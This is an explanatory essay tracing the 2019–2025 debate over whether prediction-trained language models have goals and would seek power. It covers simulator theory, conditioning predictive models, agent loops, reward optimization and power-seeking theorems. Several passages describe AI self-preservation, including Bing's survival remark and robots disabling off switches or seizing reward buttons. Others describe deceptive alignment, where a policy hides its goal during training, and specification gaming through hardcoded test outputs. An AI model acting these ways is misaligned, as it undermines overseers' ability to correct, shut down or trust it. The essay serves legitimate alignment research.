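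Bereska and Gavves also describe two ways a simulator could produce dangerous agency. An agent can appear among the simulacra, or developers can deliberately make one by fine-tuning the model with reinforcement learning. Because of the second possibility, they don't count GPT-4 as a GPT in their sense.

### Why pretraining does not reward steering

The case for treating a predictor differently from the coffee robot depends on how its developers score it. In pretraining, the loss, which the training algorithm tries to reduce, is

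L = Σ −log p(next token given the real preceding text),

summed over all the tokens in the data. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1, that token adds nothing to the loss. The lower the probability it gave, the larger the penalty.

Suppose that after a certain passage the next word is "because" 70% of the time and "and" 30% of the time. A model that predicts exactly those odds has an expected loss of

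−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) = 0.611 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If it predicts 50/50 instead, its expected loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693 nats, which is 0.082 worse.

Now suppose that the words after "because" are hard to predict and add 2 nats to the loss, while the words after "and" add only 0.1. The model's total loss would fall if "and" came up more often, but predicting 50/50 doesn't change how often it does, because the text already exists. The later words still add 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 1.43 nats on average, so the total loss is 0.082 nats higher than if the model had predicted 70/30.

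The result changes if the next word is sampled from the model's own prediction and training then scores the model on the continuation. At 50/50, the expected loss on the later words is now 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05 nats. That is 0.38 nats lower, while the loss on the next word is only 0.082 nats higher, so training will push the model towards text that it finds easy to predict.

In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Training evaluates the first network only on the images it produces, so it could avoid things that are hard to draw. In an appendix, janus describes one such network for anime drawings that always posed its characters with their hands hidden, since hands are hard to draw convincingly. A pretrained language model can't avoid difficult material in this way, because it has to predict whatever text the data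 contain.

As the essay acknowledges in a note, training does shape the network's computations on early words partly for their usefulness later, because they feed into its predictions of later words. But this influence runs through the network's internal signals and doesn't alter the text, so it doesn't train the model to misstate the odds of "and".

The model minimizes this loss by giving each word its actual probability, rather than by committing to the likelier one. Someone paid for each correct guess, by contrast, should say "because" every time and will be right 70% of the time. Mixing the two words 70/30 would lower that to 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). janus cites this difference as one reason that "utility maximizer" describes an ideal text predictor badly. Other reasons are that people seldom act optimally for their goals, different passages record conflicting goals, and many tokens, such as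 the year in a date, aren't anyone's attempt to achieve anything.

When people use the model to generate text, its outputs become its inputs, so it can steer what it later sees. Pretraining hasn't rewarded such steering, but the trained network might do it anyway. The essay's main claim assumes that GPT is "inner-aligned", meaning that the network does what its loss rewards and hasn't acquired some other aim during training. Critics soon questioned that assumption.

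### What *Simulators* kept from the older theory

Alignment researchers had concentrated on agents, according to janus, for three reasons:

1. Agents are dangerous on theoretical grounds, such as instrumental convergence and the orthogonality thesis.
2. Reinforcement learning creates agents, and in the 2010s it looked like the way to build artificial general intelligence.
3. Agents are powerful and profitable, so people will probably build them.

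The essay calls the first reason "conceptually self-contained" and says it "remains compelling". Only the other two reasons, which depend on the state of the world, had weakened. By 2022 most of the excitement in AI was about models trained by prediction, which did well at tasks such as writing, where reinforcement learning had made little progress.

*Simulators*, the best-known statement of the simulator view, accepts the inference from goals to power-seeking but disputes the assumption that the most advanced AI systems will be the kind of agent the inference is about. It treats instrumental convergence as convincing, so it is not a refutation of that theory. The two weakened reasons for making that assumption have since regained much of their strength, because developers have gone back to reinforcement learning to improve language models and now sell them as agents.

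In another passage, janus uses the inference to test an idea held by some heavy users of GPT-3, that it is an agent that cares only about playing roles. An agent that valued correct prediction should try to make its text easier to predict, improve itself and prevent anyone from shutting it down, as agents with almost any goal should according to the theory. Such behaviour would be very unexpected in GPT, because its training does nothing to encourage it. janus therefore sees no evidence of an agent behind the roles.

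This argument has the form "if A, then B; not B; so not A", and it works only if the inference from A to B is sound. Its weak point is the evidence for "not B". GPT-3 could hardly have improved itself or resisted shutdown whatever it valued, so its failure to do either is weak evidence. The point about training is stronger, because it would apply equally to a much more capable model trained in the same way.

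The essay doesn't claim that simulators are safe. It cites another forum writer, Veedrac, who argues that a model like GPT could act, in effect, as an agent that kills you, even if it doesn't care about the consequences of its actions. The essay also leaves open what happens when every training example comes from a single agent that maximizes a reward. A predictor trained on those examples would have only one character to simulate, and it might be hard to find any practical difference between the predictor and the agent.

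### porby on instrumentality

By March 2023 another pseudonymous forum writer, porby, was asking why it seems misleading to call a predictor a utility maximizer, given that any behaviour fits some utility function. porby answered that predictors have very little "instrumentality", the tendency to take steps that have no value in themselves in order to reach a later goal. In a game that takes thousands of moves to produce any reward, almost everything a successful player learns is an intermediate step. A predictor is scored as soon as it makes a prediction, so there are no intermediate steps between the prediction and its score.

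Between these extremes, porby describes ways to make prediction more like the game. If a critic scores a long passage as a whole, the model can score higher by choosing an early word that makes a good ending more likely. If the model had to explore a building, collect clues and trick gatekeepers before submitting a prediction, it would have to learn a lot about tricking them. RLHF resembles the critic because it rewards complete answers. The change from predictor to agent can therefore be gradual, depending on how far training separates an action from its score.

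*Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* makes the same point in terms of rewards. A developer who wants a robot to walk to a distant marker could reward it only for arriving, but the robot may never get there by chance and so never learn. Developers usually solve this by rewarding forward movement as well. They can keep adding rewards for how the robot moves until every output has its own score, which leaves the robot hardly any choice about how to earn reward. Pretraining is close to this limit because it scores trillions of predictions separately.

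A system that valued only giving the right output in each context would satisfy its values by giving that output, so it would have no use for money or servers. porby argues that such a system would also have no exploitable preferences and nothing to fix by becoming more coherent, and calls it "complete through shallowness". This fits Grace's account of coherence as a force that acts only on agents that lose something they care about through inconsistency.

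The utility function porby has in mind looks a lot like Shah's, which supports no predictions because he fitted it to a policy that already existed. But pretraining scores a model on something similar while the policy is still forming, so in this case the description supports the prediction that the model has had no practice in making one output worse to improve a later one.

porby expected that models with low instrumentality would mostly fail by producing nonsense in unfamiliar situations, where a more agent-like system might pursue the wrong goal competently. This was a conjecture, and porby complained that there was very little data to test it. Nor does low instrumentality in the model prevent it from simulating a dangerous agent. One commenter imagined a model that imitates ten smart people in conversation at a thousand times human speed, with access to a network and to the tools for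 improving their own AI. A user could simply tell these imitated people that they want to destroy humanity. porby agreed that even an ideal predictor could lead to disaster in a few steps, and said that the ideas were necessary for one path to safety but not sufficient.

In later posts, porby called the underlying model "goal agnostic". *Using predictors in corrigible systems* outlines how developers might use such a model to build a system that lets people correct it and switch it off, if some uncertain assumptions about training and architecture hold. *FAQ What the heck is goal agnosticism* adds that whatever people build on such a model is almost certainly not goal agnostic itself.

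### Role play

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, *Nature*, November 2023) used the simulator idea to explain how a chatbot can seem to have desires. To make a chatbot from a base model, a developer puts a hidden preamble before the user's words. The preamble describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue, and the model continues the text in character. As the conversation grows, it can outweigh the preamble, so a user can lead the chatbot into a very different role, sometimes without meaning to.

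Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot's character as a range of possible characters that narrows as the conversation rules some of them out. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user has it generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. A player who had chosen an object at the start would have to name the same one each time.

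If they are right, a chatbot needn't begin a conversation with any definite goal, which counts against the power-seeking argument's condition that the system has a lasting goal. But they also note that the chatbot could commit to an object by recording it in a hidden internal monologue. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can now do this, and they could record a plan as easily as the name of an object.

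Shanahan and colleagues deny that the simulator has any agency, beliefs or goals of its own, "not even simulated versions". In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. The paper attributes such remarks to the training text, where most characters who say "I" are human and want to live, and where many science fiction stories feature machines that attack people to protect themselves.

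This closely resembles the robot that imitates recordings of operators who sometimes disabled its off switch. Imitation should produce a different pattern of behaviour from calculation. The coffee robot disables its switch whenever the chance of shutdown is above 2%, because above that point it expects to lose more from shutdown than from disabling the switch. A model that imitates stories might resist at 1% if the prompt reads like a thriller and comply at 50% if it reads like a maintenance log.

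The difference is smaller when the model plays a skilled planner. To play the part well, it has to produce choices that respond to the odds, much as the coffee robot's do. Carlsmith requires only that treating a system as a planner yields correct predictions about it. A simulacrum could meet that condition for as long as it lasts, and software that saves its plans and feeds them back to the model could make it last a long time.

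It is less clear what a threatened character would try to protect than what the robot would. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that it might be the servers, the process that runs every current conversation, this one conversation, or a saved copy to restart later. The answer would depend on the idea of selfhood that the character had picked up from its prompt and training data. Someone who expected such a character to preserve itself would therefore not know whether to look for it copying files or defending a data centre.

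They warn against taking much comfort from the idea that a chatbot is only role-playing. If it can send email or use a bank account, a person it cheats out of real money is no better off because it was playing a swindler. They think a chatbot that plays a character with a survival instinct could do at least as much harm as a human under serious threat.

Their analysis covers base models, and they say fine-tuning with reinforcement learning may start to break down the distinction between simulator and simulacra. They cite experiments by Ethan Perez and colleagues in which some forms of RLHF made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation. They consider it no less a mistake to take that desire literally in a fine-tuned model than in a base model. Researchers still disagree about whether the personas of current models are roles of this kind, but a model trained with RLHF to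 play one part in nearly every conversation is already less of a chameleon than the GPT-3 that Chalmers described.

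## 2022–2023: how a predictor could still produce goal-directed behaviour

Even if pretraining produces a predictor with no goals of its own, people can use it to build something that pursues goals, and in 2022 and 2023 several writers worked out how. The goal may belong to a character in the generated text, or to a program that calls the model repeatedly. In both cases the power-seeking argument can apply to the whole system while the network remains only a predictor. A goal could also end up in the network itself, through fine-tuning or because good prediction requires planning, and only then would the objectors be wrong about what the network is.

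### Prompts that call up a goal-directed character

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, treat a language model as a predictor of what a "camera" will show, where the camera is the whole process that collects text from the internet and prepares it for training. In what they call conditioning, the model takes a prompt as text the camera has recorded, infers what state of the world would probably have produced it, and then predicts what else the camera would record.

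A pure predictor of this kind would be myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best prediction it can and never picks one to make later predictions easier. Hubinger and colleagues therefore don't expect it to turn the world into a supercomputer for making good predictions, unless it is predicting an agent that would do that. But a prompt can make such an agent the likely author of the text. If the model can predict well enough what the agent would do, its output will serve the agent's goal, even if the network has no goal of its own. Hubinger and colleagues add that you shouldn't trust such a model, just as you shouldn't trust a human who was doing their best to mimic a malign superintelligence.

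A user could accidentally prompt a model to imitate such an author. Hubinger and colleagues hoped that people would use predictive models for research, so they gave one of OpenAI's models the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" to continue. It wrote that there is no single solution. When they presented the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model changed its prediction to suit the new author and wrote a report that claimed to contain a solution.

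More ambitious prompts raise the question of who could have written the text at all. Suppose the model takes people to have written 99.99% of the documents in some field and AI systems the other 0.01%. One human document in a million is as good as the one the prompt describes, compared with one AI document in a hundred. The probability that an AI wrote it is then

(0.0001 × 0.01) / (0.0001 × 0.01 + 0.9999 × 0.000001) ≈ 50%.

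If the prompt describes a kind of text that is ten times rarer among human documents but no rarer among AI ones, the probability that an AI wrote it rises from 50% to 91%. A user who wanted excellent research then gets a prediction of what an AI would write. If that AI would deceive its readers, an accurate prediction of its text will also deceive them.

Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend prompts that make the model predict humans working in a world without advanced AI. They consider it highly unsafe to have a model predict itself or another AI system, which is what developers do when they ask it to continue a conversation after the label "AI:".

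### Programs that run the model in a loop

Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) is a story about a developer who has taken every precaution. The developer's model only predicts text, has no wants or memory, and can do no more at once than a person could think through in about ten seconds. The developer asks it for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests two online shops. When the developer asks for a better way, it writes a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs the code.

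Veedrac sees no hidden motive in this reply. The model only has to recognize that programs can call language models, and that the helpful assistant it is playing would know this. It lacks the actual command for calling itself, so it makes up a plausible one.

The developer doesn't run the program. As printed, it misspells one of its variables, so each request for code would omit the idea. If run, it might have crashed or ordered far too many paperclips. In the disastrous version, one copy of the model detects that the copies aren't coordinating and generates code to fix that. Later copies add error handling, a shared database and access to more computers. Veedrac describes the resulting system as evolving around the model rather than inside it.

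For this to happen, the code has to work on a machine the model has never seen, and someone has to run it. The model's answer also has to be effective at producing paperclips, although its developers trained it to give answers that people find plausible and informative. A model that was better at giving such answers might only recommend a better shop. Veedrac grants that nothing in training selected for answers so far beyond the training examples. One commenter on Veedrac's essay complained that it presents an intuition as an argument, and rejected its separation of agency from optimization power as false on any reasonable definition of the two.

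The story also partly supports the objection. The developer finds it easy not to run the program, and Veedrac acknowledges that this would have been harder if an intelligent agent had been trying to get it run.

Many people soon chose to run programs that put a language model in a loop. One of these, AutoGPT, was released in 2023 and uses models such as GPT-4. A later revision of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) cites it as a way for users to make a chatbot represent goals, form plans and act in the world, all through text. The goal is a sentence that the user types and the software keeps feeding back to the model, so the same network works towards something else if the sentence is changed. AutoGPT is therefore evidence that a system built from a predictor can act as if it had a goal, but not that the network itself has one. The goal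 is also unusually easy to inspect, since anyone with access to the program can read it.

### Outputs that return as training data

Within a single training run, a model can't change the text it has to predict. But people publish what models write, and developers collect some of it to train the next model.

Suppose people use one phrase 55% of the time and a rival phrase 45% of the time, and a chatbot that always picks the likeliest wording uses only the more common one. If the chatbot writes a fifth of the next model's training text, the common phrase's share rises to

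0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 100% = 64%.

If the first model writes two-fifths of the text, the share is 73%. The next model learns these odds correctly. The body of text has moved towards the first model's prediction, and neither model gave a false probability to bring this about.

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, describes organisms as reducing their prediction errors both by correcting their expectations and by acting to make the world match them. While its training data stay fixed, a pretrained model can only correct its expectations. Once its text enters later training data, the world also starts to match those expectations. For example, students might learn a very clear explanation of a formula from a chatbot and repeat it in papers and blogs. If the next model produces the same explanation, training will reinforce it because it now appears in the data. Over several generations, training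 would favour whatever computations produce text that people copy.

None of this requires an agent with intentions, any more than the spread of a catchy tune does, so it doesn't meet the condition on which the power-seeking argument depends. The effect also depends on how much model-written text developers leave in their data, and on successive models being similar enough to reinforce the same habits. In 2023 the loop was slow because developers trained each model only occasionally, on old text. Continual training or live access to the internet would shorten it. More speculatively, a model in a shorter loop might also learn more about the effects of its own outputs, and it would need that information to choose outputs for those effects.

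### Fine-tuning that favours one character

Hubinger and colleagues count some fine-tuning as another way of conditioning a predictor. Their example is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from the base model's probabilities. If β is the weight of that charge, the ideal result of training gives each output x a probability

π(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(r(x)/β),

where p(x) is its probability under the base model and r(x) is its reward.

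Suppose the base model would play an ambitious schemer in 1% of conversations, and the schemer's answers receive a reward of 2 while other characters' answers receive 1. With β = 1, the schemer's share rises to 2.7%. With β = 0.1, it rises to 99.6%, even though training has only selected a character that the base model could already play. Developers have used values of β as low as 0.001, but they stop training long before the model reaches the optimum these percentages describe.

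The same arithmetic would make an honest assistant dominate if raters preferred honest answers. The dangerous character therefore dominates only if the reward favours it, perhaps because its answers look better to raters than they are. On this account the network is still predicting a character, although Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether that is the best description of a model trained with RLHF.

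Ngo and colleagues expect fine-tuning to do more than select a character. They define a policy as having an internally represented goal if it regularly chooses its behaviour by predicting what will lead to the outcomes it favours. A clear example is PlaNet, which learns to model its current situation, the results of its actions and the reward that would follow. It generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts their results and refines its plan accordingly. If its reward model captures real features of the outcomes, those outcomes are its goals.

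Language models don't have separate parts like these, but Ngo and colleagues think a single network could implicitly do what those parts do. They cite small networks that learned to plan routes through unfamiliar surroundings, and one that learned to predict the results of its actions in a car-racing game even though its developers had trained it only to earn reward.

Ngo and colleagues worry most about broad goals, which apply over long periods and in new situations. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French. "Follow instructions" may be simpler for a network to represent than "follow instructions in English", so training could produce goals with fewer limits than its examples had. Ngo and colleagues also point out that many real tasks require resources. If gaining resources is regularly correlated with reward, a policy could come to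 value resources for their own sake. It would then seek power without having worked out that power serves some other goal, and a critic couldn't answer this by attacking instrumental convergence.

A broad goal might also be hard to detect. Suppose the reward favours one action but the policy's own goal favours another. A policy that looks only at the immediate result takes the action its goal favours, and training changes it. A policy that plans further ahead takes the rewarded action during training to keep its goal intact, then takes the other action after training ends. Ngo and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. It requires a policy that already has a long-term goal and enough information about its own training to protect that goal. Developers can't distinguish such a policy from one that has learned what they intended by observing its behaviour during training.

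If they are right, the goal is in the network and the objection fails for models trained this way. But they call it an open question how much existing networks plan like this, and their argument doesn't depend on the answer. They claim only that such planning will become much more common, because it makes good use of limited data and developers will build networks that can support it. The French example doesn't settle the question, since a model that only predicts what an obliging character would do would also follow instructions in French. To show that a network has goals in their sense, someone would have to find that its predictions of outcomes determine what it does.

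### Planning that prediction itself requires

We can't tell how a network makes its predictions just from how good they are. Hubinger and colleagues list several things a capable language model might be internally, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, a predictive model of the world, an agent that tries to minimize its own loss, and a deceptive agent trying to gain power. They think pretraining is relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent because prediction is such a simple objective. They also warn that if all we know about a model is that its developers trained it to predict, we can't safely use it for anything, because it could behave in any way on unfamiliar inputs.

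In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that predicting people's text can take more intelligence than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as 391, 17, 23. The writer only had to multiply 17 by 23, but a model has to factor 391 to predict the "17". If it guesses evenly among the 25 primes below 100, its loss on that number is ln 25 = 3.22 nats. If it can factor, and knows that the smaller prime comes first, its loss is zero. Training therefore rewards the model for factoring, which the writer never had to do.

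Yudkowsky makes the same point about people. An actress who can predict your mistakes can play you convincingly without being as error-prone as you are. People also spend hours on text that a model has to predict in a fixed number of steps per token. He concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as humans do.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects a text predictor to stop at human ability because humans wrote the text. Several commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accepted this point but disputed the rest of the argument. One compared predicting text to predicting what the cells of a human retina will do next. No human does that perfectly, so whether the text task is "harder than being a human" depends on how well each task must be done. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky's title describes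 the trained model, while his argument describes only its training task.

The example also provides little evidence about goals, since a program that factors numbers has none. Predicting what people with goals will write is more relevant. To continue the story of the landlord and the tenant, a network may have to work out how the landlord could get the rent and how the tenant could avoid paying it. Ngo and colleagues cite evidence from Jacob Andreas that language models represent the goals of the people whose writing they imitate. Such a network has some of the mechanisms needed for planning, but it takes the goal from the text and stops pursuing it when the next writer begins.

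Another argument is that the network itself would plan. Any predictor has limited computation, so it has to select what to work out now and what to store for later. A network that made these choices by estimating their results might predict better than one with fixed habits, and training would then favour it. This would be consequentialist reasoning, but only about the network's own future predictions on text it can't alter. It would be dangerous only if it extended to effects on the world, which pretraining doesn't reward. That might happen if the network applied the same skill in new situations after training, but nobody in this debate showed how likely that was.

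### The later dispute over *Simulators*

In 2024 the forum post *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* claimed that nobody had yet disagreed with *Simulators*. A commenter replied with a list of critics. Alex Turner thought that describing a language model as simulating things often gives a false sense of understanding, although he credited *Simulators* with pointing out that earlier speculation had missed a lot. Beth Barnes and Ryan Greenblatt had written critical posts, and Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, had called the essay's core thesis wrong.

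Habryka made that judgement in a January 2024 review that relied on Yudkowsky's argument. To him, a simulator predicts a system by repeatedly applying a rule to its current state to step it forward in time, and he doubted that GPT-4 worked like that. His main example was a web page that gives a hash, a scrambled code that is easy to compute from a text but very hard to reverse, followed by the original text. The person who made the page started with the text, computed the hash, and put the hash first on the page. Simulating that person's thoughts from the hash onwards doesn't help, because the person already knew the text. A model that predicted the text correctly would have to find it some other way.

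Zack M. Davis replied that Habryka had missed the point. He agreed that language models are predictors and probably don't work by stepping a simulation forward, and thought that janus should perhaps have chosen another word. But he credited the essay with describing the most surprising recent development in AI. A chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts possible systems into oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools, and language models fit none of these. Davis also thought that hardly anyone in 2014 would have believed that developers could copy intelligence from data by training a model to predict text. He still thought AI might kill everyone, though for somewhat different reasons than people had expected.

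Habryka accepted the phrase "prediction objective" but said that most of the essay's sentences then stopped making sense. He also asked what the looser idea of simulation rules out, since AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, steps a game forward in its search and so could count as a simulator too. Another commenter replied that AlphaZero can't be given the first twenty moves of a Magnus Carlsen game and made to continue in his style. On this reading, the simulation is the text as it is generated token by token, and the theory leaves open whether there is a simulated world inside the network.

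*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* raises a difficulty even for this reading, because a system can predict very well and still generate implausible text. In the earlier hash example, a model that can't reverse the hash predicts best by spreading its probability over many possible texts. When software draws one of them, the result almost certainly won't match the hash, so the model has written a page that no real author would have produced.

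These criticisms count against one account of how prediction works, but they don't show that the network has goals. Habryka thought the most important fact about GPT-4's training was how myopic it was, with each token scored separately. He would expect a model to develop quite instrumental forms of reasoning if it had to reason at length before its prediction was scored. porby had made a similar point about training in which a critic scores whole passages. By then, developers were no longer training their leading models on prediction alone, and one reviewer of Yudkowsky's post thought that what a pure text predictor could do no longer mattered in practice.

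## 2021–2023: whether reward becomes a model's goal

When developers add reinforcement learning to a language model's training, they score its outputs with a reward, which looks like the goal that a pure predictor lacks. If the trained model wanted as much reward as possible, even the strict version of the power-seeking argument would apply to it. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner first proved theorems that treat an agent's reward function as its goal, then argued that reward usually doesn't become a trained network's goal.

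### The theorems about optimal policies

LeCun and Zador had suggested that people fear power-seeking machines because they imagine that machines are like animals. Turner, Smith and colleagues looked for a mathematical answer in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). They asked what an optimal policy does in a Markov decision process, the kind of model Russell had used for the coffee robot. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy earns more reward.

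Suppose a robot can either switch itself off permanently or enter a corridor with three rooms and stay in one of them forever. At each step it gets a reward that depends only on where it is. It optimizes for long-run reward, so only the reward of its final state matters. If we draw the rewards of the four end states independently from the same distribution, with no ties, each is equally likely to be the highest. Switching off is therefore optimal with probability 1/4, and entering the corridor with probability 3/4. With 99 rooms, the probability of the corridor being optimal would be 99/100. Staying on is more likely to be optimal because it leads to more of the possible end states, so the result doesn't require the robot to have a survival instinct.

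The 2021 version shuffles a fixed set of rewards among the outcomes instead of drawing rewards at random. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. "Off" gets the highest reward in six of these, and the other 18 favour the corridor. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many of the shuffled reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. This is weaker than the three-to-one ratio in the example, but it also covers environments in which actions have uncertain effects.

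They define the power of a state as the average reward per step that an optimal agent could get from that state onward, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the power of being off is 1/2, because the agent has no choices left. The power of standing in the corridor is the expected maximum of three draws, which is 3/4 (the match with the earlier number is a coincidence). An action counts as power-seeking if it leads to states with more power.

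Even in these models, seeking power isn't always optimal for most goals. If the robot cared only about the next step, it would compare the reward for being off with the reward for standing in the corridor, and each would be higher half the time. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post by Turner and Logan Riggs that explains the theorems, describes an impatient agent that has about a 91% chance of preferring a state with no further choices.

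The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. If our model has three "off" states instead of one, three of the six end states are off, and the probability of entering the corridor falls from 3/4 to 1/2. The result about shutdown is strongest when the model has a single "off" state and many ways of being on.

A more serious limitation is that "most reward functions" gives every shuffling equal weight, but developers don't choose reward functions that way. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function but may still find it hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad has since argued that such theorems fall well short of establishing the catastrophic conclusion.

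These theorems support the inference under the strictest assumptions, where the agent is a perfect maximizer in a finite world it can fully observe. Turner and colleagues knew that trained policies are rarely optimal, but they expected the main conclusions to apply anyway because researchers keep trying to bring policies closer to optimal.

### What reward does to a network

Turner soon had doubts about this way of thinking. In September 2021 he told the AI safety podcast AXRP that maximizing an objective seemed an unnatural frame for getting the properties we want from advanced AI. In 2022 he argued that trained agents do not, in general, optimize reward.

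His argument is mainly about policy-gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that developers also use on language models. In the simplest version, the network produces an output a in situation s, the training software computes a reward R, and the algorithm changes the network's connection strengths w by the rule

w ← w + α × R × ∇ log π(a given s).

Here π(a given s) is the probability the network gave to that output, and the gradient ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the connections to make the output more likely. The learning rate α sets the step size, and R only multiplies the step. A large reward makes the output much more likely in similar situations, a reward of zero changes nothing, and a negative reward makes it less likely.

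For example, a tiny network might have one adjustable number, w, and give answer A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)) and answer B otherwise. At w = 0, both answers are equally likely, and the gradient for A is 0.5. In this example, the network answers A and α is 0.1.

| Reward for A | New value of w | New probability of A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.2 | 55.0% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
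| −2 | −0.1 | 47.5% |

Raising the reward from 2 to 4 has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. The network never receives the reward as an input, and nothing in the update rule requires it to represent reward or have it as a goal.

Pretraining uses almost the same rule as a policy-gradient step. It raises the log-probability of the token that a human writer put next, as though R were always 1. In a policy-gradient step, the size of the change depends on the score, but the important difference is that the model learns from its own outputs, as in porby's example of a critic that scores whole passages.

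These updates, averaged over many outputs, push the policy towards higher expected reward, so it is fair to say that the training algorithm optimizes reward. Whether the trained network also does so is a separate question, as LeCun had pointed out to Russell in 2019.

### Why a trained agent might not want reward

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. In his example, a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. A reward optimizer would want to take over the button. Turner expects the robot to care about trash instead, because the updates strengthened the computations about trash that were active when the rewards arrived.

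Training selects for agents that get high reward, but Turner doesn't think this shows that it should produce agents that seek reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, and people don't spend their lives trying to maximize their number of descendants. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for whatever always comes with it. If the goal of a maze is its only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

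Another reply relies on theorems showing that some learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward. These theorems require the agent to try every action often enough. Turner says that a real agent that did this would soon destroy itself, and that people don't have to travel across the world to get a drug just because they would find it extremely rewarding.

He also argues that a capable robot that cares about trash would not press the button. It would foresee that pressing the button would train it to care about button-pressing, and that it would then put less trash in the bin. This is Bostrom's point about agents preserving their goals, and Turner explicitly relies on instrumental convergence. Quintin Pope, who helped him develop the argument, added that the robot would probably want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values. A robot that doesn't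 care about reward may therefore still seek power.

Turner limited his claim, accepting that some people seem to value reward for its own sake and that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximizer, would seize control of its reward. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* discusses Turner's disagreement with the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Gwern's objection is strongest for systems that plan with a model of reward. PlaNet, for example, chooses its plans by their predicted reward, regardless of how policy-gradient updates work.

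In 2022 Turner argued that an agent early in training would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. But a language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning before it is ever rewarded. If it works out an answer by considering what would score well, and the answer does score well, the update can strengthen that habit. Turner had noted in 2022 that he hadn't analysed pretrained models. In 2025 he conceded the point and said he considered reward optimization more likely than he once had, though he still predicted that ordinary training wouldn't produce it.

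He also distinguished it from a more common behaviour, specification gaming, in which a system finds an unintended way to earn a high score. For example, a model might write a program that contains only the outputs the tests expect, which earns full marks under RLVR. We can't tell from such a program whether the model's goal is to get reward or to pass the tests, or whether it has just picked up a habit that training rewarded.

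In May 2023 Turner added a note to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He still thought the post was beautiful, but called it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that it gave a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. Elsewhere he wrote that he regretted each of the thousands of hours he had spent on the power-seeking work, and that he sometimes fantasized about retracting one or both papers.

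In the note, Turner no longer infers predictions about trained networks from a theorem about optimal policies for reward functions. The note doesn't withdraw any theorem or reject instrumental convergence, and Turner said in the same period that he still expected it from agentic systems whose goals depend on context. His objection is therefore to the antecedent, and it is a criticism of his own earlier work.

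### Dropping the assumption of optimality

By then Turner had already tried to repair the theory. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, found that the earlier proofs required only a decision-making method that can be redirected by changing its settings, not an optimal agent.

Suppose a decision procedure takes some setting, such as a list of rewards, and chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B. Take any setting under which it favours A. If there are n ways of rearranging the setting that make the procedure favour B, and these rearrangements never produce the same setting twice, the procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B. It follows that, among all the rearrangements of any setting,

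(number that favour B) ≥ n × (number that favour A).

The proof is a count. Each setting that favours A has n partners that favour B, and no two settings share a partner.

In the robot's case, A is being off and B is the three rooms. Whenever "off" has the highest reward, swapping its reward with any room's makes the robot enter the corridor instead. So n = 3, and the count is 18 against 6, as before. The new theorem gives this ratio, which was missing from the 2021 theorem.

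Many other procedures give the same result. A robot that always picks the outcome with the lowest utility also enters the corridor for three-quarters of the assignments, since "off" has the lowest utility in only a quarter of them. A robot that picks an end state at random enters it with probability 3/4, whatever its rewards are. The theorem also covers agents that sample a few plans and take the best one. A robot that always switches itself off, whatever its settings, is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

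Criticism of expected-utility maximization therefore can't refute the result. But the theorem holds only under a condition, and the most important part of that condition for language models is what the decision procedure can be retargeted toward. Turner and Tadepalli use the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player's first move can be up, down, left, right or a jump. Suppose that every first move except going down is fatal. A procedure that assigns a reward to each move and picks the move with the highest reward will go down under only one in five assignments, so it dies under most settings. If the procedure instead assigns rewards to the screens it could end up on, it will stay alive under most settings, because a living player can reach far more screens than a dead one.

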